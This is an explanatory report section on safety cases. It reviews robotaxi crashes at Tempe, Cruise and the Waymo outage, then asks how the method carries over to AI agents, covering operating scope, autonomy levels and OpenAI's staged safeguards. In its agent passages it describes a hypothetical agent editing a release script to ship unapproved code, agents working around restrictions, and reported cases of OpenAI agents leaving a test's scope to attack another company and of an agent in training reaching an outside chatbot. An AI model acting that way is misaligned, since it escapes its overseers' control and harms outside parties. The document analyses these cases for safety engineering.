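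A human benchmark should match the fleet's road types and weather as well as its city. Waymo says its continuously updated comparison uses human crash rates for surface streets because a benchmark that included motorways would cover different driving. If a fleet suspends service in storms but the human figures include crashes in storms, the comparison favours the fleet.

The result could also depend on which human drivers are used for comparison, since many of them drive old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for drivers in general and 90 per cent lower than for drivers of recent cars with modern assistance systems. The age of the human drivers' cars therefore explains very little of the difference.

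Researchers can calculate crash rates only for operators that publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types instead, so it can include every company that files federal crash reports, but it cannot show whether any of them crashes less often than human drivers do. Claims Journal reports that IIHS considers the current data inadequate for continuously monitoring a large expansion of robotaxis.

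The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers is strong for the places and years these studies cover. But a fleet can have a low average crash rate and still depend on a false assumption if the situation that would expose it is rare. Investigators' and companies' accounts of three events show how this can happen.

### Tempe, 2018: the operator was not watching

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. It classified her at different times as a vehicle,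 a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the system ignored her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path.

The system determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to delay hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and to rely on the operator to handle a real emergency. After that second, the system would not brake hard if the crash was unavoidable, even to make it less severe. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking system because that system's radar might interfere with the test equipment.

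The operator was streaming a video on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

The premise that the operator would watch the road failed. Uber could have checked it, because cameras inside its cars recorded the operators, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the videos. On this trip the operator spent nearly a third of the time looking down, including 26.5 seconds straight on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road. Regular reviews of a sample of trips could have revealed such behaviour before anyone died. Uber had also cut the crew from two operators to one about five months earlier. A confidence argument about human oversight would have needed revising then, because one person now had to both watch the road and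 record the system's behaviour.

Better validation could have exposed a gap in Uber's self-driving software, which could not anticipate that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Uber had already identified this scenario and trained its operators to expect it, and some of them reported encountering it.

Experience on the route could not replace these checks. Uber's test cars had driven it about 50,000 times, but even that many trips without a serious crash would have ruled out only rates above about one serious crash per 17,000 trips.

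### San Francisco, 2023: the car moved after the crash

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty robotaxi. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over. Cruise (2024) released a technical report by the engineering firm Exponent and a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on its dealings with regulators. Exponent reconstructed the sequence:

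| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The other car hits the pedestrian. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane. |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to order braking and steering. |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath. |
| 5.8 | Uneven wheel rotation triggers a stop. |
| 8.8 | It stops for good. |

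After a frontal collision with a pedestrian, the software should have made an emergency stop and kept the car stationary. Instead, it pulled the car over because it had misclassified the crash as a side impact. The woman was so close to the car that the lidar sensors used to locate the impact could detect only her raised leg. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but a map error kept the software from detecting this. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

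The argument wrongly assumed that the car could assess a collision well enough to determine whether it could safely move. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University analysed the reports and pointed out that a minimal risk condition, despite its name, is not necessarily the option with the least risk. The safest option for the person trapped under the car was for it to stay where it had already stopped.

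A hazard analysis of the car's response to collisions might have exposed the problem. An analyst using SACE's guideword "erroneous but credible" would ask what happens if the car reports a side impact when the person is in front. Testers could then have tried that case with a dummy. A reviewer looking for counter-arguments could have found the same problem by asking how the car would establish that nobody was underneath.

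In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi* (2024), Koopman suggests that the car could have waited for remote confirmation before moving. Cruise's remote staff connected within about five seconds, but by then the car was already pulling over. Waiting would have left it blocking a lane, which seems acceptable after a collision with a pedestrian.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about the first impact. Exponent doubts that the robotaxi could have avoided it, even by reacting to the other car's collision. Yet Exponent also calculated that the robotaxi could have stopped in time if it had braked no later than 0.78 seconds before impact, which was about 2.1 seconds after the other car hit the woman. This supports Koopman's view that stopping in time was physically possible. Exponent's claim that a human driver would probably have hit her too is better supported, because people typically take two to three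 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

Cruise described this as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. Those miles had therefore not tested how the car behaved in real traffic after injuring a pedestrian, so even an accurate crash rate could not show whether it would respond safely.

Cruise also failed to tell regulators what it had learned. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, but nobody mentioned it in meetings with regulators. Staff played or tried to play the full video without explaining it, and a poor internet connection disrupted several showings. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Cruise had set out to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and General Motors eventually closed the company, as *Crash Course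 for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) recounts. Independent reviewers and regulators cannot check an argument against an event if the company leaves out the facts that contradict the argument.

### San Francisco, 2025: too many requests at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a remote worker to confirm what they plan to do. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some added to the congestion while they waited. Waymo paused the service in the area and directed its cars to pull over.

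An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, and its remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute. If each car normally needs help once an hour, the staff receive about 17 requests a minute and can easily answer them all. If a power cut makes each moving car ask for help every 10 minutes, they receive 100 a minute at first. The queue grows until about 600 cars are waiting, each for about 15 minutes. The 400 cars still moving then make about 40 requests a minute, which the staff can keep up with.

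Waymo's confirmation procedure depended on remote help arriving promptly. It can when cars need help at different times, and Waymo says the procedure had worked in smaller outages. But a large outage made many cars request help at once. Robotaxis also blocked one another, as Stanford CIS observes, so remote staff might have to move one car before they could free the next. That is difficult if they treat each car as a separate problem.

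Waymo could have exposed the weakness with a load test that simulated a power cut across a whole district and compared the number of requests with the number its staff could answer. An ordinary safety analysis might miss it. SACE, for example, concentrates on a single system and does not explicitly cover several working together. An audit can miss it too. According to techyes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*, Waymo announced in November 2025 that its remote assistance had passed an audit by the German inspection company TÜV SÜD. The audit compared the programme with industry best practice, which would reveal a staffing problem in a citywide outage only if the auditors tested for one.

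Waymo responded by giving its cars information about outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests, but it makes the safety argument depend less on human oversight and more on the cars' capabilities. The 7,000 crossings provide only limited support for that change. Even if none led to a crash, they would rule out only crash rates above about one in 2,300 crossings, and remote workers had confirmed some of the 7,000.

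Koopman told Insurance Journal (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025) that regulators should now require proof that the cars would handle an earthquake. An earthquake could disable the mobile network as well as the traffic lights, so the cars might have to keep out of the way of ambulances without remote help.

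## Can the method be applied to general-purpose AI agents?

A general-purpose AI agent uses an AI model, usually a language model, to choose and carry out steps towards a goal with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A robotaxi has one kind of job, but the same agent might fix software and book flights on the same day, so it isn't obvious what its operating scope should contain.

### An operational design domain for AI

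*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes defining an operational design domain (ODD) for every kind of AI system. Khlaaf argues that most audits examine a system's general properties without considering where and how people will use it. A general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risk as a whole. Khlaaf would assess each intended use separately, as aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements.

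If an audit finds that a model translates 99 per cent of sentences correctly, the risk of using it still depends on what it translates. That accuracy may be good enough for restaurant menus, but it would leave about 20 errors in a set of 2,000 dosage instructions.

General audits still have some value, because evidence about a model could be reusable in the way an engine certificate is. Aviation authorities certify engines separately from aircraft, but an aircraft with a certified engine still needs its own approval.

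Khlaaf's ODD has five categories. One of the worked examples is a system that looks for skin cancer in images:

| Category | What it covers | Entry for the skin cancer system |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use | Human health |
| Users and agents | Everyone involved, including people whose data the system uses | End user |
| Vector | The part of the system through which a hazard arises or spreads | Training data |
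| Protected characteristics | Traits such as age, disability and race | Race |
| Assets | Things of value, such as data, money and computers | Data |

The hazard is that the training data do not properly represent some groups, so the system may miss cancer on non-white skin. Khlaaf rates this hazard 2B, meaning "critical" in severity and "probable" in frequency. The developers then reduce the risk and rate it again. Khlaaf concedes that estimating the likelihood of such failures is an open problem, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

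Assessors are supposed to consider how the categories interact, which is a lot of work. Khlaaf lists 16 roles for people, 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of asset. These alone give 2,128 combinations for a single application.

Nine of the 16 roles are for a "human in the loop", and come from the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price. In three of them, a person can prevent harm by correcting errors, taking over in a failure or deliberately slowing the process down. The other six are to justify decisions, protect the dignity of the people affected, take responsibility, stand in for human judgement, help users deal with the system, and keep a human in a job. Khlaaf warns that leaving the role vague hides risks. A company that has a manager sign every decision so that somebody is accountable has not necessarily made the system safer.

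The categories are more useful for identifying hazards than for setting limits. An agent cannot leave "race" or "money" in the way a car can leave an ODD that excludes snow. Khlaaf's baseline list, written in March 2023, also has no category for the actions an agent may take or how long it may run. Khlaaf encourages users to add categories, and anyone assessing an agent would have to do so.

### An agent that may edit code but not release it

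Suppose a company wants an agent to fix bugs in its billing software. An invented operating envelope might start like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Operating scope | Bug fixes in a copy of the billing code, with test data only and no internet access |
| Capabilities | Reads and edits code and runs tests, but often misses faults that involve two programs at once |
| Human oversight | An engineer reads and approves every change, and only engineers may release software |

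The company stores its release script alongside the code, and the release system runs whatever version of the script it finds. The agent has no permission to release anything, but it can edit the script. It does so while fixing a bug, and that night the system releases the agent's unapproved changes to customers.

Two safety objectives follow:

1. The agent shall not cause any change to reach the live billing system unless an engineer has approved that change.
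2. If the agent reaches any system outside its workspace, then all its work shall stop within 60 seconds.

The first objective concerns the result, so it covers the edited script and any other indirect route. The company could meet it by moving the script out of the agent's reach and making the release system check for approval.

For the second, stopping is a good minimal risk condition because no customer depends on the unfinished work. It would be a poor one if the agent were halfway through moving customer records between databases. Stopping also does not bring back data the agent has already sent elsewhere, so the scope allows only test data.

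The reviewing engineer has more time to decide than a driver, because a proposed change can wait until morning, but the number of changes is a problem. If the agent proposes 60 changes a day and each takes 20 minutes to read carefully, the company needs 20 hours of reviewing a day, or about three engineers. With only one engineer, it would have to limit the agent to about 20 changes a day or accept that some would be approved without careful thought.

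An agent that does exactly what the engineers want can still cause harm. Khlaaf distinguishes safety from "value alignment", which means making a system's goals and behaviour match human values, and treats alignment as one kind of system requirement. If the engineers ask for faster invoices, the agent might speed them up by removing a slow check for duplicate charges, and some customers would pay twice. Neither objective prevents this if the reviewer approves the change, so a full set would need another objective covering what customers are charged.

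### A language model that plans drone searches

*Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) applies a language model to a task with physical limits, searching for missing people with drones. Ordinary image-recognition software recognises only certain types of object, so the system uses a language model to judge whether something unexpected, such as a doll, is a clue. The model's judgement is unreliable. When asked whether a blue bicycle was relevant to the search for a cyclist on a red one, it answered yes once and no once.

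The design therefore puts some limits outside the language model's control, and no plan may override them, whatever justification the model generates. These limits include a minimum altitude, a maximum distance from the starting point, no-fly zones, and a battery reserve.

Within those limits, the drones' freedom depends partly on how certain the search strategy is. A separate statistical model assigns probabilities to five strategies. When a clue supports a strategy, the model multiplies that strategy's probability by 1 + γ, where γ is the strength of the clue, and rescales all five so that they add up to 1. In one example, a red hat like the missing girl's is floating in a lake, and γ is 0.8. If searching the water had a probability of 0.12 beforehand, it rises to

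(0.12 × 1.8) ÷ (0.12 × 1.8 + 0.88) ≈ 0.20

If the probability for searching the region around the girl's last known position started at 0.65, it falls only to 0.59, and this strategy remains by far the most likely. A drone then needs a person's approval to switch to searching the water. When several strategies are almost equally likely, the drone may switch among them by itself but must notify the operator. It may also make a short detour without asking, such as taking two minutes to inspect a red object in a tree.

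Three more language-model advisers check each plan for safety, ethical and regulatory problems, and refer disagreements to a person. They could make the same mistakes as the planner because they rely on the same kind of technology, a weakness that a fixed altitude limit does not have.

Cleland-Huang and colleagues tested the planning in simulation, using seven profiles of missing people, 20 clues and three locations. In the search they describe in detail, seven drones looked for a missing girl, dismissed a pair of spectacles and found a hat. An operator approved moving the search to the water, and a drone found the girl on the shore. The system behaved as the researchers expected, but they give no success rate and leave a comparison with a simple grid search to future work.

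The results provide little evidence about the fixed limits. The simulation left out take-off and collision avoidance, and none of the reported tests had the planner try to exceed the permitted altitude, range or battery use. Each language-model stage took 30 to 45 seconds, so the five reasoning stages would take two and a half to four minutes. That is fast enough for choosing which shore to search but too slow for avoiding a tree. The team had flown the onboard computer on two types of drone and aimed to deploy the whole system by autumn 2025.

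### Levels of autonomy for agents

The drones act alone, notify someone or ask permission, depending on the decision. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, turn similar choices into a general scale based on the user's role:

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work |
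| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Decides only when the agent is stuck or the action is risky |
| 5 | Observer | Watches and can stop the agent |

They treat the level as a design decision, separate from the agent's capabilities and surroundings, so a very capable agent can work at level 2. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) instead names its levels after the AI's role: tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. Because "consultant" refers to a person on the first scale and the AI on the second, anyone writing a safety case should state which scale they are using.

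A single level would not describe the billing agent well, because the engineer is an approver for code changes but the agent is not allowed to release software at all. The agent's developers would have to state the person's role for each type of action.

### Why the method might not transfer

Under York's guidance, analysts list a robot's options at each decision point, but an agent that can write and run programs has no short list of options. To fix a billing bug, it might decide it needs a newer software package, then a password to download it, then a way to get the password. Each step follows from the one before, although nobody mentioned passwords in the task. Showing that a set of objectives is complete is already difficult for a car, which can only steer, brake and accelerate, and would be harder for such an agent.

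Long tasks make this worse. If an agent makes an unsafe choice in an average of one step in 1,000, and the steps are independent, it will make at least one such choice in about 1 per cent of 10-step tasks but 39 per cent of 500-step tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that persistence gives a model more opportunities for unwanted actions. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, OpenAI found new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed, and paused access.

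An agent's capabilities also change with each new model or tool. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed to considering at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It must revise a report if further training changes what a model can do or if new integrations increase the risk. A company could make such a change to the billing agent at any time by connecting it to email. Better capabilities can also weaken the safety argument. Better brakes rarely make a car more dangerous, but a better model may get around a restriction in a way its predecessor never noticed.

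Unlike the rain a self-driving car must handle, an AI agent can look for ways around a restriction by reading an error message, working out what is blocking it and trying another route. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents left the intended scope of a test and together attacked another company's systems.

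Failure rates measured in ordinary use can therefore be misleading. Suppose one attempt to get past a barrier has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If 10,000 agents each made one independent attempt, the chance that at least one would get through would be about 63 per cent. Agents that shared what they learned could have a better chance. OpenAI has put 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

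### Limiting access instead of listing tasks

Developers can limit an agent's access without predicting everything it will do. If the billing agent has no direct or indirect way to release software, it cannot release software during any task, even one nobody anticipated. The quantitative risk norm for cars similarly limits harms instead of listing scenarios.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, applies this approach in three stages, with different safeguards as a model gains access to more systems and people. 日本時事新聞 summarises them:

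| Stage | Where the model works | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | In employees' real work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | With the public and other organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

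Classifiers are programs that detect dangerous requests or actions. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training the model or withhold its release.

Such a decision needs something like a safety case. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and said that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

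The research stage has the most concrete safeguards. Three layers of isolation separate the models from the internet, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break through them. This is a good response to the worry that agents search for gaps, because the testers search for them too. But the next model may find gaps that current models miss.

OpenAI has also shortened its response time. On 20 September, an agent in training used a badly configured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. A central control system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and output also stops if that system fails.

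The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do, which took up most of the delay in September. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet, so nobody has to make that decision. Detection still takes time, and an agent that takes one action a second could take 900 in 15 minutes.

The step from research to internal deployment is harder to justify. OpenAI says it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, but safety depends more on alignment once a model leaves isolation. Good behaviour in isolation may not carry over to internal deployment, which is a different operating scope. OpenAI therefore runs further tests before internal deployment, including replays of past coding work, and generally requires employees who use its coding tool to turn on a check that refers risky actions back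 to them.

The pause in access to the model for long tasks shows both the benefit and the drawback of deploying in stages. It came before the public had the model, but after OpenAI's own employees and systems had been exposed to the failures.

The company with the billing agent could also start the agent on code that no customer depends on, and record how often reviewers reject its changes and why. A low rejection rate would support giving it more code to edit under the same review. It would be weak evidence for letting the agent release software without review, because the mistakes that reviewers had been catching would then reach customers.
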